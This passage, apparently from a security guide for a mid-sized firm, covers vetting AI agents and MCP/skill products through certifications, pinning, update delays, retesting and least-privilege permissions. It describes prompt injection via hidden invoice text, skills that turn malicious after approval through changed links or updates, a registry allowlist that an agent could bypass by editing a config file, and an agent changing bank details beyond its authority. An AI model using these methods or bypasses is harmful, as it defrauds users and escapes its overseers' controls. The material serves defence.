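The firm can avoid part of this conflict by giving the invoice agent a supervised trial once it has passed its tests on invented data. The agent reads copies of real invoices as they arrive and writes draft entries that can't reach the accounts system. A clerk enters the same invoices without seeing the drafts, and someone compares the two sets of entries. Three months would provide about 1,500 runs, enough to bring the limit down to one failure a month if every draft were correct. The trial would still expose those invoices to the vendor, so the firm should first remove anything that would cause serious harm if stolen.

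## Relying on assessments made by others

The firm can give the invoice agent a three-month trial, but it can't do that for every product its staff request. Often someone else has already checked a product, and the firm could accept their judgement. First it needs to know whether the assessor examined the version and set-up it plans to use, and whether the assessor ever rejects products. It also matters who pays for the assessment and who bears the loss if it is wrong.

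### Registry and marketplace review

A listing in the official MCP Registry guarantees very little about a server. According to the registry's *Moderation policy*, its maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but they leave up servers with bugs or security vulnerabilities. For closer review, they rely mainly on the package registries that store the code, such as npm, and on the sub-registries that build on the official list. A firm that installs a server straight from the official registry therefore misses any review by a sub-registry. npm's review may not make up for this, since npm still distributes the unsupported servers in which Glow Labs found serious flaws.

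When the MCP Registry's maintainers remove a server, they mark its entry as deleted but usually leave the details readable, and the people who run other catalogues decide whether to remove it from theirs. The registry's *Terms of service* (2025) disclaim responsibility for the listed servers and recommend that users evaluate each one.

Besides running its scanners, ClawHub has an AI model judge whether a skill's abilities match its stated purpose and whether its instructions stay within that purpose. The model also judges the installation method, the passwords and keys the skill asks for, and any lasting privileges. Cao and colleagues collected these judgements for software engineering skills in June 2026. The model rated the installation method "OK" for 68% of skills, but the scope of the instructions for only 23%. It raised a concern about scope for 24% of skills and about passwords and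 keys for 20%. ClawHub listed these skills anyway, so a listing isn't approval, and users have to read the judgements.

Other marketplaces give more favorable ratings. SkillNet rated the safety of 81.9% of its software engineering skills as good and the rest as average. SkillHub's scores also cluster near the top of the scale. The marketplaces hold different skills, so their ratings aren't directly comparable, but a safety rating can't help users avoid the worst skills if none are rated poor. SkillsMP, the largest source in the study, provided no ratings.

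Large cloud and software companies run marketplaces for agents too, and the invoice agent's vendor may cite a listing in one as evidence of quality. The firm should read that marketplace's rules before giving the listing any weight, because the marketplace's review could include a security test or only confirm that the vendor exists and its billing works.

### Skill cards and private catalogues

A skill card is a short document that accompanies a skill and describes its purpose, author, required access and testing. A card for the PDF skill would save the analyst time, but it would still be the author's account. It could leave out the connection to the author's website, as the skill's description does, and the author's signature wouldn't make it more accurate.

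A signature is more useful when it comes from a reviewer. Suppose the firm's security team reads the PDF skill, deletes the version check and signs the result. Anyone at the firm can then confirm they are installing the copy the team approved. The team can keep approved copies in a private catalogue, so it reviews each product only once, however many employees want it.

GitHub supports private catalogues of MCP servers for its Copilot programming assistant. According to GitHub's *Internal MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Insiders* (2025), employees can easily find and install approved servers through these catalogues, and administrators can choose a "Registry only" setting that blocks all others.

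The blocking is weaker than the setting's name suggests. According to GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement*, the setting checks only a server's name or ID, so a user can bypass it by editing a configuration file. An agent with permission to edit files could presumably do the same. GitHub instead recommends a centrally managed settings file, where rules are based on web addresses and users can't override them.

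The firm could also use a catalogue that another company has reviewed. According to Stacklok's *Registry*, the company's team has reviewed and verified every MCP server listed there. Before relying on this review, the firm should ask what the team looked for and which version it examined.

### What certificates cover

The vendor of a hosted agent is more likely to offer a certificate or an auditor's report. The most familiar is SOC 2, a report in which an accounting firm assesses a service company's controls, such as who can open its customer records. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) governs it. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were well designed on a particular date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over several months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the vendor chooses whether to include other topics, such as processing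 integrity, which is whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Processing integrity matters a great deal for invoices.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. To certify a vendor under it, a certification body checks whether the vendor has suitable policies, responsibilities and procedures, such as those for assessing the risks of a new AI product. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025), sets requirements for the certification bodies, including competence and impartiality.

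AIUC-1 is a certification specifically for AI agents. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance for AI agents, launched it in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls for risks such as prompt injection and unauthorised actions. An auditor collects the evidence and AIUC tests the agent.

The accounting firm Sensiba (2026) announced in November that it had become a fully accredited AIUC-1 assessor. Sensiba says an auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts. Even a perfect result would apply only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who adapts to the agent could do much better, as VeriGrey did.

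| Assessment | Who checks | What they examine | How often | Who pays | Who bears the loss if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official MCP Registry | Its maintainers | The publisher's name; malware and spam | At listing, with limited checks later | The project and its backers | The user |
| ClawHub | Scanners and an AI model | Files, instructions and requested access | Before listing | The registry | In practice, probably the user |
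| Private catalogue | The firm's staff | Whatever the firm chooses | Whenever the firm chooses | The firm | The firm |
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | The vendor's general controls | Usually every year | The vendor | The buyer, unless the vendor's contract covers it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A certification body | How the vendor manages AI | Every year, with full renewal every three | The vendor | The buyer, unless the vendor's contract covers it |
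| AIUC-1 | An accredited auditor and AIUC | One or more agents and the controls around them | Yearly audit and quarterly tests | The vendor | The buyer, unless the vendor's contract or insurance covers it |

Even a vendor with all three certificates would leave the firm with important questions about the invoice agent.

| Certificate | What the firm learns | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
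| SOC 2, Type 2 | Whether the vendor's security controls worked during the audit period | Whether hidden text in an invoice can make the agent change bank details |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | That the vendor has a process for managing AI risks | Whether this agent has passed any test |
| AIUC-1 | That AIUC tested an agent of the vendor's choice | Whether the test covered the firm's set-up, and how accurately the agent enters the firm's invoices |

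SOC 2 is still worth having because its auditors examine controls that should make it harder to break into a vendor's systems. In the Drift and Context.ai attacks, intruders broke into the vendors' systems and then stole access tokens.

The main thing to check about an AIUC-1 certificate is its scope. Zeltser points out that the framework doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent to certify, with which tools and data. The vendor could certify a version that only drafts invoice entries, then sell the firm one that also edits supplier records. Documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and effects on society. Zeltser also advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

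AICPA and AIUC now offer a joint certification that combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. The certification should give a buyer more information about both the company and its agent, but the buyer would still have to check which agent it covered.

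Few finance products have AIUC-1 so far. In November, BlackLine, which makes software for finance departments, said it was the first "agentic financial operations platform" to earn the certificate (Bramwell, 2026, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*). A firm that required AIUC-1 when buying an invoice agent would probably have very little to choose from.

### Who pays the assessor

A vendor that pays for its own assessment can switch to a more lenient assessor next time. Zeltser warns that auditors compete for repeat business and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged trust in SOC 2.

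AIUC has further conflicts of interest. It writes the framework, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. The Cloud Security Alliance describes a four-to-eight-week process in which AIUC's staff also help the vendor find and fix weaknesses. This can make the agent safer, but AIUC later tests work it advised on. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

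AIUC's founders reply that the company insures the agents it certifies, so it would lose money if those agents caused losses. They also point out that insurers helped create UL Labs, which tests electrical appliances, and crash tests for cars. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing," AIUC's Kvist told Fortune (2025).

The insurance argument has some force, but it depends on the losses reaching the insurer. If the Hartley fraud looked like an ordinary change of bank details, perhaps nobody would blame the agent. Any loss above the policy's limit would also fall on someone else. The comparison with cars is weaker, because every buyer of a car model gets much the same car that was crash-tested, whereas an agent's behaviour depends on the tools and permissions each buyer gives it. Criminals can also study a certified agent and adapt their attacks to it, a problem that crash tests don't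 have.

### What developers disclose about testing

Vendors can also publish their own test results, but few do. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had disclosed by the end of 2025. They used AI models to find 95 candidates and kept those that were publicly available, general-purpose and able to act with little supervision. Each also had to be popular or come from a major developer, such as a company worth at least $1 billion.

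Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents, websites and demonstrations. They did not test the agents. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and the developers had four weeks to send corrections. Only 23% replied, and four gave substantive comments.

| What the developer disclosed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to report security flaws, sometimes with a reward | 18 |
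| Results on tests of ability | 9 |
| Any internal safety results | 5 |
| A safety report on the agent itself, not only its model | 4 |
| Documented safety testing by outsiders | 3 |

The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields. Agents for businesses had the highest share of empty safety fields, at 66%, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight of its safety fields.

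Business vendors tended to offer compliance certificates instead of test results. HubSpot, for example, listed SOC 2 among the standards its Breeze agents met and named a company that had tried to break into them, but gave neither the method nor the results. Other developers published safety tests of the underlying model but not of the agent itself. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, the lead researcher says many developers "tick the AI safety box" this way. Staufer and colleagues warn that such documents can give buyers false assurance, because an agent's safety also depends on its tools, its memory and how it plans.

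A developer with an empty field may still have run tests, since some companies share results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. The Index also excludes specialised products like the invoice agent, and its information is almost a year old. But if companies worth billions publish so little, the firm will probably have to ask its vendor for test results.

### Public standards in late 2026

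A public standard could give buyers and vendors a common set of tests. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-developed standards (SiliconANGLE, *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production*, 2026). The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expected the initiative to cover security controls, agents' identities and permissions, and methods for testing agents. NIST took comments on agent security until 9 March.

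The initiative began with consultations rather than a standard that vendors could meet. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence what large buyers require. If a vendor says it follows NIST's work on agents, the firm should ask which document it means and whether that document is final. Gunter Ollmann of Cobalt Labs, which sells security testing, told SiliconANGLE that standards alone won't prevent abuse and that organisations also need continuous testing with simulated attacks. He has a commercial interest in this view, but the evidence on attackers who adapt supports it.

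Other public efforts are also at an early stage. In July, the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, announced a focus group on keeping agents identifiable and under human control (Constantin, 2026, *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*). Britain's technology department, DSIT, published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) under a government that has since left office.

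The EU's AI Act is binding, but its duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date covers uses such as screening job applicants or judging a person's creditworthiness, and the later one covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Entering invoices probably falls into neither group, so the Act is unlikely to require the firm's vendor to produce safety documents.

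The Act would matter more if the firm wanted a recruitment agent for an office in the EU. The vendor would eventually have to document and test the agent, and the firm would have to supervise it and follow the vendor's instructions. Until those duties apply, the firm can ask for the same documentation in its contract.

### The economics of shared review

Buyers who can't tell careful vendors from careless ones won't pay extra for care, and this can drive careful vendors out of business. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. Suppose a careful invoice agent costs its vendor £9,000 a year to supply and is worth £12,000 to a buyer. A careless one costs £3,000 to supply but is worth only £4,000, because it is likely to cause losses.

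If half the agents on sale are careful, an agent picked at random is worth £8,000 on average, and no sensible buyer will pay more. A careful vendor would lose at least £1,000 on each sale, so it leaves the market. Once buyers realise that only careless agents remain, they will pay no more than £4,000. With these figures, careful vendors can survive only if they supply at least 62.5% of the agents.

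A reliable certificate would solve this by letting careful vendors charge up to £12,000, and they would gain from buying one if it cost less than £3,000 per customer. But the certificate has to be hard for careless vendors to get. If 90% of careful vendors and 60% of careless ones could pass, a certified agent would have only a 60% chance of coming from a careful vendor, compared with 50% without a certificate. If just 10% of careless vendors could pass, the chance would be 90%. The firm should therefore ask an assessor how many applicants fail or have to make serious changes before they pass.

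Shared review also avoids repeated work. If 300 clients each spent a 35-hour week checking the same invoice agent, they would spend 10,500 hours in total. A single team could examine the agent much more thoroughly in 1,000 hours, saving about 90% of the time. No single client has much reason to pay for that team, because the other 299 would benefit for free. This is one reason the vendor usually pays, despite the conflict of interest. Clients could avoid that conflict by sharing the cost through a trade association.

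Central review has drawbacks. A vendor may have to wait weeks for an assessment before it can sell a useful product. A small company may not be able to afford an assessment, and someone who publishes a free PDF skill has no income from it to pay for one. A reviewer that controls access to a market can also favour its own products or its partners'.

The most serious drawback is that all of a reviewer's clients share its blind spots. Suppose a central reviewer with 300 clients has a 90% chance of finding a particular flaw, and an ordinary firm has a 30% chance. If 20 firms checked independently, there would be a 99.9% chance that at least one of them found it. If the central reviewer misses it, all 300 clients are exposed, and most have stopped checking for flaws themselves.

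Separate checks by each firm add less protection than they seem to, because firms often use the same scanners and questionnaires and so tend to miss the same things. A firm that finds a flaw may also buy another product without warning anyone. A firm can reasonably rely on a good outside review for whatever is the same for every client, such as how the vendor stores its tokens. It should still check its own permissions, test the product on its own data, such as invoices, and report any flaw it finds to both the vendor and the assessor.

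### Questions and contract terms for the vendor

The firm has the most influence before it signs. For the invoice agent, it could ask for the following.

| Question | Contract term |
|---|---|
| Which agent, tools, model version and data did each assessor examine? | The full reports and the latest test results, not only the certificates |
| Have testers adapted prompt injections to this agent, and how often did they succeed? | Permission for the firm to test the agent with its own hostile invoices |
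| How does the vendor store clients' access tokens, and do they work only from its own addresses? | Cancellation of all tokens as soon as an intruder may have reached them |
| Which other companies receive the firm's invoices? | A named list, notice of additions, and no use of the data for training |
| How will the firm learn of a new model or new tools? | Notice before the change, and a right to leave without penalty |
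| What would the firm receive after an incident? | Notice within a fixed number of hours, and logs that include the text the model read |
| Who pays if the agent causes a payment to a criminal? | A liability limit that reflects the possible loss, and proof of insurance |
| What happens to the firm's data when the contract ends? | Deletion by a fixed date, with written confirmation |

The term on tokens would have helped in the Context.ai case, and the term on logs would let the firm trace a fraud like the one in the Hartley case to the hidden sentence behind it.

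The liability limit needs particular care. Suppose the firm pays £6,000 a year and the contract limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the agent caused an £80,000 payment to a criminal, the firm would bear £74,000 of the loss. Insurance helps only if the policy covers clients' losses and this kind of fraud. The firm should also ask whether the policy's limit applies to each client or is shared among them all. If a thief used stolen tokens to rob 300 clients, a shared limit of £1 million would provide about £3,300 each.

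A large vendor may refuse to change its standard contract for a firm of 400 people. The firm can then reduce its risk, for example by having a clerk approve every entry the agent drafts. If the vendor won't share any test results either, the firm should look for another supplier or use ordinary invoice software. The PDF skill has no vendor for the analyst to negotiate with, so she has to depend on the firm's own reading and tests.

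## Keeping an approval valid when the product changes

The invoice agent's vendor can promise to announce changes, but nobody has to tell the analyst when her PDF skill changes. Either product could change within a week of the firm approving it, but the approval covers only what the reviewers examined.

Most changes are unrelated to attacks. In *MCP Servers Change Under You*, Dubey (2026) describes six problems with the MCP servers his web agency relies on, including expired sign-ins, missing tools and wrong results. He warns that an agent carries on as if nothing had happened.

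### What can change, and who would notice

| Part | How it can change | Can the firm detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The author releases a new version | Yes, for files the firm holds; no, for a hosted agent |
| Dependencies, the other packages that the code needs | The installer fetches a newer package | Yes, by comparing lists of installed packages |
| Tool descriptions | The operator rewrites the text the model reads | Yes, if the firm saved a copy to compare |
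| Linked instructions | Someone edits a web page that the agent follows | Partly, because a site can show reviewers and agents different pages |
| Remote service | The operator changes the program on its servers | Only if its responses change |
| Underlying model | The vendor switches to another one | Only if the vendor says so or the results change |
| Owner | The author sells the product or loses control of the account | Sometimes; a sale may be public, but a stolen password isn't |
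| Domain | It expires and a stranger registers it | Usually, from public registration records |

The best figures on how often products change are for MCP servers. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers in the official MCP Registry that had more than one version by August. The description, packages or web address had changed for 51.1% of them. In 40.6%, the meaning or destination had changed while the identifying names stayed the same. Most of that group had an edited description, and the edit could be as minor as a spelling correction.

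More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. At least half of the servers that changed in any way did so on the day they first appeared, so a reviewer who took a week would often have approved something out of date.

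These figures leave out changes to tool descriptions, because the registry doesn't record them. *ETDI* (2025) explains that the software that connects agents to servers often ties a user's approval to a tool's name and doesn't check the tool's definition again. In March 2026, *MCP-38* (2026) reported that this software still didn't alert users when a definition changed.

Comparing definitions would still miss a change in what a tool returns. *ProbeID* (2026) describes sending the same requests repeatedly to 16 servers over 77 days. Seven tools drifted from their original answers, although every recorded server version stayed the same. One of these tools reports current conditions, so its answers should change. An automatic comparison can find such differences, but someone has to decide which ones matter.

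### Clean at first, harmful later

On 15 September 2025, a developer uploaded a package called postmark-mcp to npm, copied from an MCP server for sending email through the Postmark service. The first 15 versions were harmless. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, contained one extra line that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer, according to The Hacker News (2025). OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of flawed and malicious packages, also lists 1.0.16 as the version in which the package turned malicious.

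The security company Koi, which discovered the change, estimated that about 300 organisations were sending 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day through the package. It based this on download counts and a guess about how many users were active. Koi sells a product that blocks such packages. The Hacker News reports 1,643 downloads in total. Koi also says the package had become part of developers' daily work, but going by the dates, the hostile version came only two days after the first upload. The fifteen clean versions before it are therefore weak evidence of a good record.

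A firm could correctly have approved version 1.0.15, but accepting the next version automatically would have been a mistake. The firm could also have avoided the package altogether by checking the publisher, since Postmark says it had not published its MCP server on npm. The developer later deleted the package from npm, but that did not help people who had already installed it.

In June 2026, the security company AIR showed that a skill can become dangerous without any change to its files. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR built a skill for designing web pages and got it accepted into a popular collection. For help installing a Google design tool, the skill directed the agent to a web address that AIR controlled. The address at first led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried rated the skill safe. Once people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with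 instructions to download and run a script. The script was a harmless test that only sent AIR the user's email address.

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed those figures, and AIR was launching its own skill marketplace at the time. The method is better documented. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the skill's acceptance on GitHub and found the file still public in September. Comparing fingerprints would not have revealed the change, because the skill's files stayed the same. A reviewer therefore has to treat any linked page the agent will follow as part of the product, and either save a copy of it with the skill or remove the link.

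Criminals used a similar delay the following month. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, a security company's report on its own discovery, describes an attacker who copied the skills of an AI tool called Paperclip and published them under a lookalike name. The skills.sh registry showed the first installations on 5 July, when the skill files were still exact copies. On 11 July, the attacker added setup instructions that led agents to run a program that stole passwords and keys. Zenity noticed the skills on 1 August. Vercel, which owns the registry, and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity reporting them.

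By then, the registry's counters had recorded more than 1.7 million installations across this group of skills. Zenity doesn't know how many people that represents, because the counters don't track unique users and one person may have installed several of the skills. A firm that reviewed the skills on 8 July would have found nothing wrong with their files, but could have received the hostile instructions with its next update.

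In both criminal cases the publisher was an impostor, but an update from a genuine publisher can also be malicious. In November 2025, a self-spreading program compromised the MCP server package of Postman, which makes tools for programmers, according to OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025).

### Pinning the product and what it depends on

Pinning means fixing the exact version that may run. To do it fully, the firm has to take three steps:

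1. Specify a version number, such as 1.0.15, instead of "latest". New releases then don't install themselves. But a version number is only a label, and someone who controls the place where the files are stored can put different contents behind it.
2. Record a fingerprint of the contents. The installer calculates the fingerprint of each copy it downloads and refuses any copy that doesn't match. This protects the product's own files, but not the packages it fetches.
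3. Lock the dependencies. A lock file lists every package the product needs, including the packages that those packages need, with a version and a fingerprint for each.

A firm that skips the third step may be running new code every few days without knowing it. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports on tests in which Corelight, a network security company, set an MCP server to run one fixed release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, though its own version number never changed. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including one that handles encryption.

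The problem arose because the program that launched the server ignored the project's lock file and fetched whatever package versions met the author's general requirements. Zorz mentions no hostile package among them. But the servers on that computer connected to 11 management systems, including the firewall, and a hostile package would have had the same access.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation could fetch new dependencies at every start, or at each new installation or build. The sample wasn't random, so the share among all servers could be quite different. Corelight also installed five servers once from lock files and turned off update checks. Over two weeks, the servers started 457 times and their packages never changed.

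In September 2025, someone published malicious versions of 18 widely used npm packages. Stacklok's *Examining the impact of npm supply chain attacks on MCP* explains that the official TypeScript kit for MCP depends on them indirectly. A firm could have pinned its MCP server correctly and still received a malicious package.

Pinning only some of the packages can increase exposure to malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates to npm projects. In projects with at least 498 dependencies, pinning only the packages that the project names directly didn't reduce this exposure and could increase it. About a quarter of the GitHub projects in the study were that large. A lock file pins every dependency, but an npm package can't pass its lock file on to the people who install it, so the firm has to make its own for any MCP server it installs from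 npm.

### How soon to accept an update

Pinning blocks repairs as well as attacks. On the day Corelight froze one of its servers, 40 of the packages in the lock file were already older than the versions the launching program would have fetched. Some missed updates fix security flaws. Before the version of 28 October 2026, the reference MCP server for Git, a system for tracking changes to code, could escape the one project folder the user had allowed, according to rulestack (2026), in *A nested .git file let the Git MCP server out of its --repository*. A firm pinned to an earlier version would still have the flaw.

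The firm could install every update immediately, wait a fixed time, or read the changes before accepting them. Updating immediately makes most sense when attackers are already using a known flaw. He and colleagues note that malicious updates are less common than accidental flaws, but many flaws are hard to exploit, while a malicious update can do harm at once.

The argument for immediate updating is weaker for skills. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied the histories of 84,200 skills on GitHub. Only a small fraction of the changes that skill developers made for security reasons reduced the risks a scanner reported. Scanners disagree so often that this doesn't prove the changes were useless, but it gives the firm little reason to install them immediately.

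A waiting period relies on other people to find a malicious release first. The table shows how long discovery took for the postmark-mcp package, the Paperclip skills, and two packages that the Paperclip attacker published on PyPI, Python's main package registry.

| Malicious release | Available from | Time until discovery or public report | Stopped by a one-day wait? | Stopped by a seven-day wait? |
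|---|---|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | 17 September 2025 | 8 days | No | No |
| Paperclip skills | 11 July 2026 | 21 days | No | No |
| First PyPI package | 13 July 2026 | Under 2 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Second PyPI package | 20 July 2026 | Under 1 hour | Yes | Yes |

Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives the date of Koi's report on postmark-mcp. A firm that waited seven days would have accepted the update the day before that report. In the four cases here, a seven-day wait would have stopped no more than a one-day wait, while a 30-day wait would have stopped all four. Four cases are too few to settle the best length, but they suggest that waiting works much better where people or scanners examine new releases quickly, as they do on PyPI. A one-day wait would also have avoided the altered Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace.

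Waiting periods are now a standard option in software tools. GitHub added one to Dependabot, its program for updating dependencies, in July 2025, and npm and several other installers offer one. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had adopted Dependabot's waiting period. Most of the 135 chose seven days. The study didn't measure whether waiting had prevented any attacks. If every user waited, a malicious release whose harm only shows in use might take longer to discover, though scanners can examine it on the first day.

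Of the three policies, only reading the differences doesn't depend on somebody else. Anyone who compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp would have seen a single new line adding a recipient to every email. Docker, whose software runs programs in containers, applies this policy to its catalogue of MCP servers, which fixes each server to an exact state of its code. When someone proposes an update, two AI agents examine the changes and a person makes the final decision.

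Nobody has published how often such reviews catch malicious updates, and a patient attacker can disguise one. In 2024, an attacker planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, after spending a long time winning the maintainer's trust.

The firm could combine the policies by pinning everything it can, holding routine updates for seven days, and having someone read the differences before accepting an update. For an announced security fix, it should skip the wait but still read the differences, because an attacker could describe a malicious release as an urgent repair.

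### When to repeat which checks

After each update, the firm can repeat only the checks whose results the change could affect. Repeating every check would take too long, and most of the results would be the same.

| What changed | What the firm repeats |
|---|---|
| The product's files | A scan and a reading of the differences; a behavioural test if any code changed |
| Dependencies only | A search for known flaws and malware, then a short test |
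| A tool or its description | A reading of the new text, and a fresh look at what the agent's tools can do together |
| A linked page | A reading of the page, as if it were part of the product |
| The model | The trial tasks, including the prompt injections |
| The owner, publishing account or domain | The identity checks, with updates on hold until they are complete |
| A subcontractor | The questions about data and the contract terms |
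| The product's purpose or access | Everything, as for a new request |

The last row matters most. If the vendor adds a tool that lets the invoice agent email suppliers, the firm should treat this as a new request even if the vendor calls it a minor improvement. The firm should also keep to the review dates in its inventory, because it won't notice every change.

### Freezing the PDF skill

The firm can freeze the PDF skill almost completely. Its security team has already deleted the version check and signed an approved copy. Suppose `extract.py` needs a package for reading PDFs, which needs 11 others. The team lists the exact versions of all 12 in a lock file, installs them once, and sets the skill to use only those copies. It then records a fingerprint of every file so a scheduled check can report any change.

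The analyst will probably miss few improvements. Huang and colleagues studied only skills with more than three recorded changes and found that even most of these receive little maintenance. Cao and colleagues found that most of the software engineering skills they collected from ClawHub were still on their first version.

The package that reads PDFs needs more attention than the skill because it handles files from strangers. If someone discovers that a specially made PDF can take over the program, a frozen copy will stay vulnerable until the firm replaces it. The analyst, as the skill's owner, should receive security notices for all 12 packages. The agent that loads the skill will also change, and a new model may interpret the same instructions differently. When the model changes, the analyst can rerun the skill on five old reports and compare the new tables with the earlier ones.

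### Rechecking the invoice agent

The firm can't prevent the invoice agent from changing, because the vendor can change the code, the instructions or the model overnight. Approving only a specific web address doesn't help. Red Hat (2026) points out that the operator of a remote MCP server can change what the server returns without triggering any review or test on the user's side. The firm could ask the vendor to keep the same model version for six months, if the model provider allows it. Otherwise, the firm has to rely on the notice period in its contract and on its own tests.

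Changing only the model can greatly change how a product behaves. In peralice's test, Claude Fable 5.2 took the tempting shortcut much less often than Fable 5.1. A future model change might make the product's behavior worse.

The firm can keep a set of 60 old invoices with known correct entries and run them every week through a separate mailbox and a copy of the accounts system. If errors are independent, a run of 60 would have about a 95% chance of showing at least one error if an update made the agent mishandle 5% of invoices, but only a 45% chance if it mishandled 1%. The firm should add a few invoices containing malicious instructions and change them regularly, because an agent that resists last month's wording may follow new wording.

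A weekly test can leave a fault undetected for several days while the agent continues to handle about 115 invoices a week. This is another reason for a clerk to approve each entry. If the agent fails a test it used to pass, the firm should stop using its drafts and enter invoices by hand until the vendor explains what changed and the agent passes again.

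## Limiting access, watching behaviour and removing an agent

Some harmful products will pass every check, however often the firm repeats them, so the firm also has to limit the damage an agent can do. The main way to do this is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task.

In May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partner agencies likewise advised organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Their guidance lists dozens of measures without ranking them, so a firm of 400 people has to work out which ones are worth the cost.

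### A separate identity

If the finance director connects the invoice agent through her own account, the accounts system can't distinguish her actions from the agent's. The firm should give the agent its own account, with a named employee as its owner.

In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team that skips this step to meet a deadline. The team lets a purchasing agent use an existing service account (an account for programs) that has broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's authority. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. To find out what happened, the team has only chat records, fragments of prompts and tool logs.

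A separate account for the agent requires little more than a licence fee and an hour of set-up. But it won't limit what the agent can do if the firm copies the finance director's permissions to it.

The analyst's agent has the same problem on her laptop. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* warns that an agent running under a user's login can impersonate that user. The analyst could run hers under a second, restricted account instead.

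### Tokens that are less useful to a thief

Most access tokens work for anyone who holds them, so the Drift intruder could use stolen ones. A token that expires after an hour is useless to a thief who finds it the next day. However, the vendor usually also stores a refresh token, a longer-lived credential for getting new access tokens, and a thief who takes both can keep renewing access.

The blog post recommends a standard called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which ties a token to a secret key:

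1. The vendor's server creates a private key and a matching public key.
2. The email service links the token to the public key when it issues the token.
3. With every request, the server sends the token and a fresh signature made with the private key.
4. The email service refuses the request if the signature is missing or wrong.

Someone who copied the tokens from the vendor's database couldn't use them without access to the private key, so the vendor should store the key separately. The vendor and the firm's email service both have to support the standard, and the firm may not be able to make either do so.

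Another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, lets an application request more precise permissions, such as permission to create draft invoices in one account instead of general access to invoices. This also works only if the accounts system supports it.

NIST is still working on how to apply such standards to agents. Its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes a demonstration project and consists mostly of questions. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict which actions it will need to take. The project excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help much with products from unknown publishers.

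The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has since published a summary of them and, in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). NCCoE is still inviting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and has no finished guide there. The firm can already use NIST's final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, published in September (NIST, 2026), although they cover tokens in general.

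### The invoice agent's permissions, before and after

The firm can answer the question about unpredictable actions from its own records. During the three-month supervised trial, it can list every call the agent made and grant only the permissions those calls needed. The result might look like this:

| Access | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Account | The finance director's | The agent's own |
| Email | Read, send and delete in every mailbox she can open | Read the shared invoice mailbox |
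| Supplier records | Read and edit, including bank details | Read names and supplier numbers |
| Bank details | Read and edit | Ask whether an invoice's details match the record, and receive yes or no |
| Invoices | Create, edit, delete and approve | Create drafts of up to £5,000, at most 40 a day |
| Payments | Approve | None |
| Shared files | Everything in the finance folder | None |
| Access token | Valid until someone cancels it, from anywhere | Valid for one hour, only from the vendor's addresses |

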